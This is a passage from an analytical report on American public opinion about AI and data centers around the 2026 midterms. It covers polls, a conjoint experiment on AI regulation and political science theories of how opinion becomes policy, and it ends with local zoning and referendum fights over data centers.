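According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the exit poll majority combines people who called data centers "crucial" with people who called them "a major factor." The pollsters let voters rate data centers separately from other issues, so someone who gave either answer could say the same about the economy, health care and immigration. In Cygnal's survey, however, a person who chose the cost of living could not also choose AI.

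Ruth, the invented bookkeeper from Indiana with a sign in her yard, could honestly have given the two surveys different answers. She would tell an exit pollster that data centers were a major factor in her vote, because she had thought about the one proposed near her home. If Cygnal asked what drove her vote, she might say grocery prices.

The Associated Press and NORC asked 1,119 adults before the election which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five issues. AI's 35% is a substantial share, but most of those people probably named several other issues too.

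The table shows how the figure for AI or data centers changes with the question.

| Pollster | Who answered, and when (2026) | What the figure counts | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit polls, reported by CBS News | Voters, November election | Data centers were a major factor | over 50 |
| AP-NORC, reported by EconoTimes | 1,119 adults, Oct. 8–12 | AI is among the most important issues for their vote | 35 |
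| Gallup, reported by EconoTimes | Registered voters, Oct. 1–19 | Data center construction is extremely important to their vote | 30 |
| NBC News, reported by Reason | Voters, October | AI data centers are the most important issue facing the country | 3 |
| Cygnal, reported by Mills | After the election | AI is what drove their vote | 1 |

The share of people who call an issue important drops most when they have to pick a single issue, but it also drops when the rating is stricter. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% counted the Iran war among the most important issues, while 47% of Gallup's respondents called the situation in Iran "extremely important." The two pollsters sampled different groups, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Some questions in the table were about AI and others were about data centers, which many voters see as separate issues.

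Voters put economic issues first however pollsters asked the question. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters told the Pew Research Center the economy was very important to their vote. The economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) found that supporters of both parties wanted the next Congress to concentrate on making life more affordable and ending the war.

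Senior congressional staff expected AI to rank low among voters' concerns in the midterms. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The share naming AI or data centers was similar among Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff.

The low figures may understate AI's importance. Reason argued that the midterms were a "data center election," and pointed out that practically nobody would have put data centers first in 2024, compared with 3% now. It also argued that voters object to data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, so some of the anger about data centers shows up in polls as concern about the cost of living. That is plausible for people like Ruth. But many voters who put the cost of living first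 were presumably thinking of rent, food or medical bills, and the NBC poll doesn't separate them from people worried about data centers.

### How many votes the issue could move

A simple calculation shows what these percentages could mean for an election. Suppose that a share *d* of voters decide on AI alone, and that one candidate is clearly more critical of AI than the other. Of these voters, 70% choose the critic and 25% choose the opponent, while the remaining 5% skip the race or vote for somebody else. The 70 and 25 are invented, but they are close to the 72% who opposed a local data center and the 21% who supported one in a September Quinnipiac University poll. The critic's margin of victory then changes by:

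$$\text{effect on the margin} = d \times (70 - 25) = d \times 45 \text{ points}$$

If 1% of voters decide on AI alone, as Cygnal's figure suggests, the critic gains 0.45 points. The gain is 1.35 points at the 3% in the NBC poll and 4.5 points at 10%. A gain of 0.45 points would rarely decide an election, though it sometimes could. Dozens of votes separated the candidates in Mississippi's Senate race on the morning after the midterms, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

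The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Voters can tell which candidate is more critical of AI. If both candidates oppose data centers, the issue gives neither an advantage.
- Without AI, these voters would have split evenly between the candidates. If they would have favored the critic by *b* points anyway, the effect is only *d* × (45 − *b*). With *d* at 1% and *b* at 30, it falls to 0.15 points.
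- The same people would have voted either way. An issue that brings new voters to the polls can have a larger effect.
- People who vote on AI alone hold the same mix of opinions as everyone else.
- AI has no effect on how anyone else votes.

The fourth assumption probably makes the estimated effect too small. If single-issue voters came only from the 17% of adults who called AI extremely bad for society in the October ABC News poll and the 2% who called it extremely good, they would split about 89 to 11 against AI. The effect at 1% would then be about 0.8 points instead of 0.45.

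The fifth assumption may matter more, because an issue can influence people who don't put it first. Suppose AI makes half of all voters 1 percentage point more likely, on average, to choose the critic. Each point the critic gains is also one the opponent loses, so the margin moves by 2 × 0.5 × 1, or 1 point. This is more than twice the effect of the 1% who vote on AI alone. The exit polls are consistent with small influences of this kind but don't measure their size, because voters who call an issue "a major factor" aren't reporting how much it changed their choice.

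It is hard to reconcile a 10% share of voters in each party voting on AI alone with the national voter poll that ABC News published, which had answers from nearly 80,000 people. In that poll, 34% of voters were Democrats, 33% were Republicans and 33% were independents or something else. Only 6% of the Republicans voted for a Democrat for the House, and 2% of the Democrats voted for a Republican, so fewer than 3% of all voters crossed party lines for any reason. If 10% of each group had voted on AI alone, split 70 to 25 in favor of the candidate more critical of AI, and had seen the Democrat as that candidate, 7% of Republicans would have voted Democratic for this reason alone. That is more than the 6% who did so for all reasons combined. A share of 1% or 3% would be consistent with the poll.

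Any effect of AI on the vote is more likely to show up among independents, who made up a third of the electorate and favored Democrats by 56% to 39%. But neither these figures nor the exit polls show how many independents would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

### What the exit polls show about data centers and the vote

CBS News reported that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, and that this opposition had benefited Democratic candidates. In another article, CBS News (2026) found that Ohio opponents of local data centers voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race. This correlation doesn't show that opposing data centers led people to vote for Democrats, since people who already preferred Democrats could also have disliked data centers.

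The Republican voters in the same polls are a reason for doubt. Most of them also opposed a new data center in their area, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Either their opposition was not strong enough to outweigh their party, or they didn't think the Democrat would do anything different about data centers.

In another post-election survey, battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Hart Research conducted the poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, so the result needs a second source. Even if accurate, it doesn't show that data centers won Democrats votes. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026), which draws on NBC's exit polls, reports that voters preferred Democrats on the economy and nearly every other issue, so the advantage on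 data centers may simply be part of the party's general advantage. CBS News (2026) attributed the Republicans' losses to economic issues.

Campaign advertising offers some evidence against the idea of a data center election. Reason acknowledged that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. The article's explanation is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats could not use the issue to stand apart. If so, the first assumption in the calculation above is wrong. Alternatively, candidates who were already struggling may have been more willing to try a new issue.

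### Whether people still choose safety over innovation

A voter may want AI regulated and still object to the downsides of regulation. Ordinary poll questions about regulation don't require people to weigh the two, but conjoint experiments come closer to doing so. In these surveys, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, and researchers compare how often people choose packages with and without a given feature.

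Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three features:

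| Feature | One version | The other version | Preferred across the seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI | Safety, by 12 points |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms | Government, by about 3 points |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level | International, by about 3 points |

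Purpose had by far the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a 12-point difference. These figures include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, the 12-point effect implies a clear preference for safety, which people chose about 60% of the time, though they still chose innovation about 40% of the time.

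Americans, like Britons and Germans, had one of the stronger preferences for safety. They also preferred rules written by government to rules written by technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that most people choose safety over innovation. But choosing safety didn't involve any personal loss, even a hypothetical one, such as a delayed medical treatment, a higher bill or a lost job. Lundgren and Tallberg only described AI's benefits, including productivity at work and efficiency in policing, before each set of choices. Innovation may also have seemed remote to people who don't expect to gain from it.

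In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development. But about two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many respondents may have seen a slowdown as a benefit. A stricter test of their support would be to ask whether they would give up something they want in exchange for the standards.

Lundgren and Tallberg also checked how carefully people answered. One question told respondents to ignore what it seemed to ask and select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list. About 39% of the full sample and 43% of the Americans failed, though this check was harder than most. The respondents came from online panels, which have the same weaknesses as other opt-in samples. The preference for safety was slightly stronger among people who passed, so careless answers probably made the effect look smaller than it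 was.

People also tended to choose whichever proposal was listed first, picking it in 55.8% of pairs and the second in 44.2%. That gap of almost 12 points is about as large as the boost a proposal got from aiming at safety. The researchers put each feature first and second equally often, so the order didn't distort their averages. But the preference for the first proposal means that many of the choices took little thought.

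### When party leaders take a side

The partisan gap on AI could widen if people adopt their leaders' positions. An experiment could measure this by telling a random half of the respondents what a party's leaders think about a policy, then asking everyone for their own view. Any difference between the halves would be the effect of hearing the leaders' position. Without an experiment, we can only observe what supporters do after their leaders speak, when other things are changing too.

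Many Republicans have not followed Trump on data centers. Reason described Trump as perhaps the only national politician to speak well of data centers, yet most Republican voters in the exit polls opposed having one nearby. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event as Buchanan, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that had voted to restrict data centers.

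But Republicans also received cues from other party leaders. By November 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and some other Republicans had raised concerns about data centers and electricity rates, as Fortune (2025) reported. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more skeptical as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills. A Republican who opposed a data center could therefore find support within the party. Because leaders were divided, the exit polls are weak evidence of what would happen if all of them took Trump's side.

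Opinion about the pace of AI may respond more to party leaders than opinion about data centers does, because it is harder for people to judge for themselves how fast AI should develop than to form a view about a large building nearby. Trump's argument against a slowdown is one possible reason fewer Republicans said "too fast" in AP-NORC's September poll than in YouGov's earlier one.

Findings on ideology differ between countries and methods. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on the left and right had similar preferences about regulation. They classified people by their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so the result doesn't show whether Americans follow their party. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found a larger role for politics in an earlier German survey. They modeled how answers to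 different questions depended on one another in telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on which side people intended to vote for and whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The findings may differ partly because voting intention is closer to party loyalty than economic opinions are. The German interviews also took place before the European Union had adopted its AI law.

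### When people hear the other side

In Buchanan's focus groups, opponents of data centers called the buildings "soulless" and said nobody really worked in them. When they heard that data centers support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some answered that those services already worked well, so they saw no need for more data centers.

This is a reasonable reply to a weak argument, since existing services don't show why a town needs another building. It doesn't show that opponents would reject every argument or offer, such as a guarantee on electricity prices or a large payment to local schools. Focus groups are also small, and Buchanan described only some of the participants. To find out how many people an argument persuades, pollsters would need to show it to a random half of a large sample and compare the two halves' answers.

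### Settled opinions and answers made up on the spot

A survey respondent has a settled opinion if they held it before the interview, would give the same answer next month, and would keep it after hearing a decent argument against it. Other respondents have never considered the question and base their answer on whatever comes to mind, perhaps a recent headline or the question's wording. These answers are sincere, but a small change in the interview could have produced different ones.

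There is good evidence that some opinions about AI are of this second kind. When pollsters offered a middle option on whether AI was good or bad for society, far fewer people chose either side. In the conjoint experiment, the preference for government rules over company rules was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of choices than in the first, a difference about as large as the average preference. People also rated the less popular kinds of regulation above neutral, including proposals from technology firms and those meant to promote innovation. Many respondents seem to like the idea of regulating AI without having strong views on what the rules should do.

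Some people also have little information about the issue. In a June poll of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, 48% had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, and 33% a lot about data centers and technology infrastructure.

Other evidence suggests that views are settled. In the conjoint experiment, the preference for safety held in all three areas of AI use and didn't change significantly with the order of the questions. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two rounds of interviews, the share who said the government had done too little rose by only 3 points. This small rise is weaker evidence, because changes of mind in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If 10% of respondents had switched to "too little" and 7% had switched away, the total would also have risen by 3 points.

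Opposition to local data centers is harder to interpret. It rose by 12 points between the same two rounds, which PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* presented as a sign of rapidly growing opposition. A year before the midterms, according to Fortune, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. In Quinnipiac's poll the following September, only 21% supported one. The questions were different, so the gap between 44% and 21% doesn't exactly measure how much support fell.

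Opinion more likely changed so quickly because people learned about the projects, heard their neighbors complain or saw their electricity bills rise than because their original opinions were weak. Answers made up on the spot should vary in both directions, and these moved mainly in one. Many of these people may now have firm views. But opposition may not stay at its current level, since opinion has already changed quickly and new information could also lower it.

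Many Americans seem settled in their general preference for caution on AI, but their views on the details of regulation look much less firm. Politicians can be fairly confident that voters want AI to be safe, but less confident that voters who tell pollsters they want more regulation will support a particular bill.

Even a firm opinion may have little influence on a vote for Congress, because voters must choose between candidates who take positions on many issues. Ballot measures let them vote on one issue separately. In November, voters decided 41 local measures related to data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them, according to Mills.

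## How public opinion becomes policy, and when it does not

Voters can make law directly through a ballot measure, but most policy depends on officials, who have two main reasons to do what the public wants. First, parties that compete for votes tend to move toward the middle of the electorate, because the party closer to the typical voter usually wins. Second, officials may avoid anything that could anger voters by the next election, even on subjects voters are not yet thinking about. Both reasons depend on voters punishing a party or official over the issue, and few voters in 2026 seem to have chosen a candidate because of AI alone.

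### How often policy follows opinion

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012) illustrates the method with the question of whether the government spends less on space exploration after public support for that spending falls. Page and Shapiro found that opinion and policy often moved together, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. In studies of this kind, policy moves in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, according to *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, so the link is real but modest.

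Agreement between public opinion and policy doesn't prove that opinion caused the policy. Leaders may have persuaded the public first, or a war or recession may have changed both. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion influenced policy more than the reverse, but warned against assuming that American government is responsive in general.

Large changes in opinion are unusual. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined 1,128 survey questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, opinion never changed by as much as 6 percentage points. Nearly half of the significant changes were smaller than 10 points, and changes of 20 points or more usually took years. By that standard, the 12-point rise in opposition to local data centers within about four months of 2026 was large and fast. The 3-point rise in the share of adults who said the government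 had done too little about AI would not have counted as a change. If Page and Shapiro's 1983 findings still hold, we should expect policy to change sooner on data centers than on AI models.

The 1988 paper also gives a reason to take polls seriously even if many respondents make up their answers on the spot. Random errors by different people tend to cancel out, so the overall result can be steadier than individual opinions. Errors in the same direction, such as those caused by a leading question, still skew the result.

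### Whose opinion counts

A policy can match public opinion because officials listened to the public, or because they listened to someone else who agreed with the public. To separate these explanations, Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favored a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with a middle income and among affluent people (the 90th percentile of income). They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

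The table shows their estimates of how strongly each group's position predicted the outcome. They put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Whose position | Effect when considered alone | Effect with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have a lot of influence when their preferences are considered alone, but their effect almost disappears when the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups are held constant. A proposal had about a 30% chance of success whether few or many average citizens wanted it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18% to 45%.

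The three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so whether a particular proposal succeeds depends mostly on factors outside this model.

Other researchers have disputed the result using the same data. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people took the same side on 89.6% of the proposals. They disagreed on only 185. The affluent got their way on 98 of those and the middle on 87, a difference that could be due to chance. But the affluent did have an advantage in getting new policies adopted. Proposals that only they favored were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle favored.

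A group can get the policies it wants without having any influence over them, as Gilens (2015) argued in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. If officials listen only to the affluent, middle-income people still get their way when the two groups agree, but they have no protection when the groups disagree. Enns had argued that policy ends up about where it would if officials followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, he accepted that the situation Gilens described was a worrying possibility but disagreed with him about its extent and implications.

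The newest criticism concerns the statistics. In some of his work, Gilens analyzed only proposals on which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 points. This seems sensible, because cases of agreement can't show whom officials followed. But Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showed that it can make the poor look powerless even when they are not. Four invented proposals show how:

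| Proposal | Support among the poor % | Support among the rich % | Chance of success % |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 30 |

The rich support policies A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support C and D more than the rich do. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor has a 10-point higher chance of success. Across all four policies, this relationship disappears. A and D have the same chance of success, although more than twice as many poor people support D. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

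After Enns adjusted for the problem in the real data, the estimated effect of poor people's opinions rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and that of affluent people's fell from 0.46 to 0.31. This still doesn't prove that the two groups have equal influence. In the invented table, the chance of success also rises steadily with support among the rich, so a government that ignored the poor could have produced the same numbers. Enns's simulations confirmed that in the real data, too, the opinions of different income groups are too similar to show whose opinion officials followed.

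The 2014 study used all 1,779 questions, so Simpson's paradox doesn't directly explain its result. Enns objects instead that the result depends heavily on how much of the similarity between income groups' opinions the researchers attribute to survey error. When he treated the public as a single group, its opinion predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. That model doesn't separate out the affluent, so some of the public's apparent influence could belong to them.

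In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether any of this changed the political conclusion much. The data no longer support the claim that ordinary people have no influence. But they don't show that billionaires lack special influence, because none of these studies measured billionaires' opinions. Enns points out that two public school teachers in California could have earned enough together to count as affluent.

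Everyone in this dispute agrees that policy is hard to change. Gilens and Page found that changes favored by 80% of the public were adopted within four years only about 43% of the time, and those favored by narrow majorities about 30% of the time. Interest groups contributed to this because they opposed proposed changes more often than they supported them. The lack of a comprehensive federal AI law by December 2026 is weak evidence that public opinion has no influence, since most popular proposals fail even on subjects that have been in politics much longer.

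### Why small groups organize better than large ones

Interest groups matter in both sets of results, so it matters who can form one. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few people with a lot at stake usually organize better than many people with a little at stake each, even if the many have more at stake in total.

Suppose that new power lines for data centers cost $130 million a year. A state commission can charge the five companies that need them, or it can spread the cost over the state's 2.6 million households. Each company stands to lose $26 million a year and each household $50. Someone who cares only about money will campaign if

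$$\Delta p \times B > C$$

where *B* is what they stand to gain, *C* is the cost of campaigning and *Δp* is how much their effort raises the chance of winning. The figures here are invented.

| | One household | One company |
|---|---|---|
| At stake each year (*B*) | $50 | $26 million |
| Effect on the chance of winning (*Δp*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected gain (*Δp* × *B*) | $0.0005 | $2.6 million |
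| Cost of campaigning (*C*) | $60 for an evening at a hearing | $1 million for lawyers and lobbyists |

It makes sense for the company to campaign and for the household to stay home. If every household gave $1, they would have $2.6 million for lawyers. But each household would get the lower bill whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Olson called this the free-rider problem.

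The same reasoning explains why a data center's neighbors may organize when the state's electricity customers don't. Suppose that 40 households next to the site each expect their home to lose $20,000 in value. Together they would lose $800,000, far less than $130 million, but each household has 400 times as much at stake as an ordinary customer has in a year's bills. The neighbors also know one another and will notice if someone skips the hearing.

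Olson recognized that an organization can get around the problem by offering benefits that only members receive, such as insurance or discounts, and using members' dues to pay for lobbying. Consumer Reports, which signed the September letter to the Senate on AI safety, already had an audience for its product reviews. A group devoted only to AI safety has less to offer individual members, because everyone would benefit from safer AI whether or not they joined. It is therefore likely to depend on large donors or on allies like Consumer Reports.

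Gilens and Page found a pattern that fits Olson's argument. Business groups as a whole had almost twice the influence of mass-membership groups, but an individual business group had no more influence than an individual mass-membership group. Business had the advantage mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute.

Olson's calculation leaves out anger, principle and loyalty to neighbors. Ruth's yard sign would not be worth putting up if she only wanted to save $50, but she put it up anyway. People who oppose AI for moral reasons may organize more easily than the calculation implies.

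### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. Each combination produces a different type of politics.

| Type of politics | Who gains | Who pays | What usually happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A few | Many | The few get their way with little opposition | Federal preemption without strong federal standards |
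| Interest-group | A few | A few | Organized groups fight, and the public mostly watches | A data center permit |
| Entrepreneurial | Many | A few | The policy fails unless someone rouses the public | A frontier AI safety law |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | It depends on whether most people think the policy is worthwhile | A tax on everyone to retrain workers |

A data center permit is a matter of interest-group politics because it concerns a particular site. The developer, the landowner and construction workers gain, while the neighbors live with the noise and the loss of farmland. Both sides are small and have good reasons to attend the hearing. Higher electricity bills are an argument against this classification because they can affect a whole state, but a utility commission usually decides how to share those costs in a separate proceeding. That proceeding is closer to client politics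 because a few companies gain and millions of customers each pay a little.

A frontier AI safety law would impose most of its direct costs on a handful of companies, while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of disaster. In Wilson's theory, such a law needs an entrepreneur, meaning a politician, activist or journalist who makes the public care. The standard example is Ralph Nader, whose book on dangerous cars helped bring about federal auto safety rules in 1966. AI companies could answer that the costs would also be widespread, because regulation would slow medical progress or help China. If most people believed this, the issue would move into what Wilson called majoritarian politics. A safety law could also help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals, a possibility discussed in theories of regulatory capture.

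Preemption is the hardest to classify. It is client politics in that AI companies would gain a great deal from no longer having to follow different state laws, while the many people who lost a state's protections would mostly be unaware of it. But state legislators and attorneys general would lose power, and they are few, well organized and used to lobbying Congress. When they fight back, it becomes interest-group politics. This may help explain why the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, a result we would not expect from client politics alone.

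These placements depend on what people believe about costs and benefits, so both sides have a reason to argue about them. A company that wants a permit will talk about tax revenue for the entire county, and its opponents about everyone's electricity bill.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business is strongest when voters aren't paying attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians had little to gain by learning the details. They relied on business for expertise, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. Executive pay did anger voters, and managers found it harder to keep politicians out of that issue.

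In this theory, a lobbyist's technical knowledge matters less when an issue is prominent, because a legislator can win votes by opposing the lobbyist's client. On an issue that gets little public attention, a lobbyist who understands the subject can be a busy legislator's main source of information.

The 1983 finding that policy follows opinion more closely on salient issues supports Culpepper. The evidence from Gilens and Page is more mixed. Their data contain only issues that pollsters thought worth asking about, and they acknowledge that narrow matters, such as a tax break for one company, are underrepresented. They may therefore have missed many of the quiet business victories that Culpepper describes. Yet business groups had substantial influence even on the issues in their data, so some public attention isn't enough to remove their advantage.

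The public can notice one part of an AI law and miss another. Suppose a bill requires outside audits for any company that spends more than $100 million on training a model. The audit requirement makes the news, but only lobbyists and a few specialists notice when a committee raises the threshold to $500 million, which exempts most of the companies. Voters may see the bill pass and believe they have won. To test Culpepper's theory on AI, we therefore need to compare the results of widely reported votes with what happens to definitions, exemptions and enforcement budgets.

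### Why demand for regulation can fall

Public demand for a policy may fall because the government has acted. Christopher Wlezien, who later worked with Branham and Soroka on the study of the rich and the middle, described this in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. In Wlezien's model,

$$R = P^{*} - P$$

where *P\** is the amount of policy people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is how much more they ask for. Wlezien tested the model on government spending in the United States and found that demand for more spending tended to fall after spending rose.

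Suppose that people want AI regulation at 60 on an invented scale and the current level is 20. If a new law raises the level to 50, they go from wanting 40 more to wanting only 10 more, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Polls would show a sharp fall in the share who say the government has done too little, and journalists might report that the public had lost interest.

The model works only if people notice what the government does. If they don't hear about a law, their demand for regulation should stay the same. If they think a weak law is strong, their demand may fall even though little has changed in what companies have to do. The voluntary "constitution" that AI executives signed at the White House in September could have this effect if people mistake it for regulation.

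People may also want more regulation if AI becomes more powerful or causes more visible harm. If the level they want (*P\**) rises as fast as the actual level (*P*), polls will show steady demand despite new laws. This makes the model harder to test on AI than on spending. A fair test would compare similar people in states with and without a strong, well-known AI law.

### Sudden events

Laws often come in bursts. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon explained that a "policy window" opens when three things that usually develop separately come together: a problem that people recognize, a proposal that could address it, and a political situation in which leaders want to act. The window often opens after a disaster or an election and may close within months, so people who only then start drafting a bill may be too late.

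Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a related theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). For long periods, a small circle of officials and businesses controls a policy and describes it in favorable terms, such as progress or jobs. Change comes quickly when the subject's public image turns negative and opponents take the dispute to officials outside the circle. Nuclear power was one of their main examples. Opponents of AI could likewise go to county boards, state legislatures or courts when Congress won't act.

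Both theories assume that the public usually pays little attention. According to a description of a book by Stimson, a political scientist who studies long-term changes in opinion, change likewise happens only when events overcome the public's normal inattention. Page and Shapiro also found that nearly all significant changes in opinion had identifiable causes, such as wars, economic changes and news reports.

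A triggering event is easy to find after a law has passed, because something alarming has nearly always happened in the previous year. The theory is more useful if we say in advance what would count as one. For AI, it could be a single incident that causes deaths or widespread disruption, that news organizations cover for weeks, and that officials attribute to an AI system. If such an incident occurred and Congress still did nothing within a year or two, that would be evidence against the theory but would not refute it, since Kingdon also requires a ready proposal and willing leaders.

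### What each theory predicts for AI

Several of these theories can be right at once, because they concern different stages between opinion and law. Olson's theory, for example, is about who organizes, and Culpepper's is about when organization is most effective. The table gives a prediction from each theory that evidence about AI could support or weaken.

| Theory | Prediction for AI | What would count against it |
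|---|---|---|
| Page and Shapiro: policy follows large, lasting changes in opinion | Governments restrict data centers sooner than they regulate frontier models | Officials approve data centers as readily as before, despite years of majority opposition |
| Gilens and Page: average citizens have little independent influence | Popular AI bills fail if industry and affluent people oppose them | Strict AI laws often pass over the opposition of both |
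| Enns: public opinion and interest groups both matter | Among AI bills that industry opposes, the more popular ones pass more often | Popularity makes no difference to whether these bills pass |
| Olson: small groups with high stakes organize best | Neighbors of data centers organize before ordinary electricity customers do, and AI safety groups depend on large donors or existing organizations | A large national group forms and lives on small donations, with nothing to offer members except its cause |
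| Wilson: the distribution of costs and benefits shapes the politics | A frontier AI safety law passes only after someone rouses the public, while preemption advances when its opponents are unorganized | A costly safety law passes with no public campaign, or preemption fails with no organized opposition |
| Culpepper: business wins when voters aren't watching | AI companies lose more of the widely reported votes and win more of the disputes over details | Companies do equally well on prominent and obscure questions |
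| Wlezien: demand falls as policy increases | After a strong AI law that people know about, fewer say the government has done too little | Demand stays the same where the law is well known, and people's preferred level of regulation has not risen |
| Kingdon, and Baumgartner and Jones: change comes in bursts | Major AI laws follow shocks or changes of power and use proposals that already existed | Major laws pass steadily with no connection to events, or repeated shocks produce none despite ready proposals and willing leaders |

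AI may be a better test of the dispute between Gilens and Enns than most issues, because upper-income adults expect to gain from it more often than lower-income adults do. If the two groups also differ in their support for particular laws, it should be easier to see which group officials follow. We would learn more from a bill that most people want but most affluent people oppose than from one that both groups support.

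## Local opposition to data centers

Public hostility to AI has had its clearest effect on data centers. A company doesn't need a town's permission to train a new model, but a data center needs land, electricity and often a large water supply, and local officials control much of that. In a small town, a few hundred angry neighbors may be enough to vote those officials out. The neighbors are also the kind of group Olson expected to organize well, because there are few of them and each has a lot to lose.

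### How residents can stop a project

The rules differ between states, and developers often seek several approvals at once, but a large project usually goes through these steps:

| Step | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a site | Developer, landowner and power company, often in confidence | Persuade owners not to sell, if word gets out |
| Rezoning or annexing the land | City council or county board, after a public hearing | Press officials to refuse, vote them out or, in many places, force a referendum |
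| Tax breaks and development agreement | City council or county board | The same, though some city charters rule out a referendum |
| Site plan or special permit | Planning commission or zoning board | Ask for limits on noise, height and water use, or appeal to a court |
| Electricity supply | Power company, grid operator and state utility commission | Object in the commission's proceedings |
| Water and air permits | Water utility and state environmental agency | Comment, or sue if the agency breaks its own rules |
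| Building permits | Local staff | Very little, because staff must approve plans that meet the code |

A referendum lets voters overturn a decision that officials have made. Courts generally allow one on a rezoning, which changes the law for a piece of land, but not on a site plan, which applies existing law. Residents therefore have the most power early, sometimes before they know who the developer is. If the land is already zoned industrial, the developer may not need a rezoning. This gives local governments a reason to write rules before any developer arrives, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a growing number doing so.

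In February 2026, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents filed 1,529 signatures for a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. They needed 1,122, or 35% of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings in November, by about 80%. By contrast, a campaign to ban large data centers statewide needed 413,487 signatures.

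Collecting signatures doesn't guarantee a vote. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on the city's tax breaks for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the disputed ordinance itself and could then pass a different one without waiting for an election.

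### The ballot measures of November 2026

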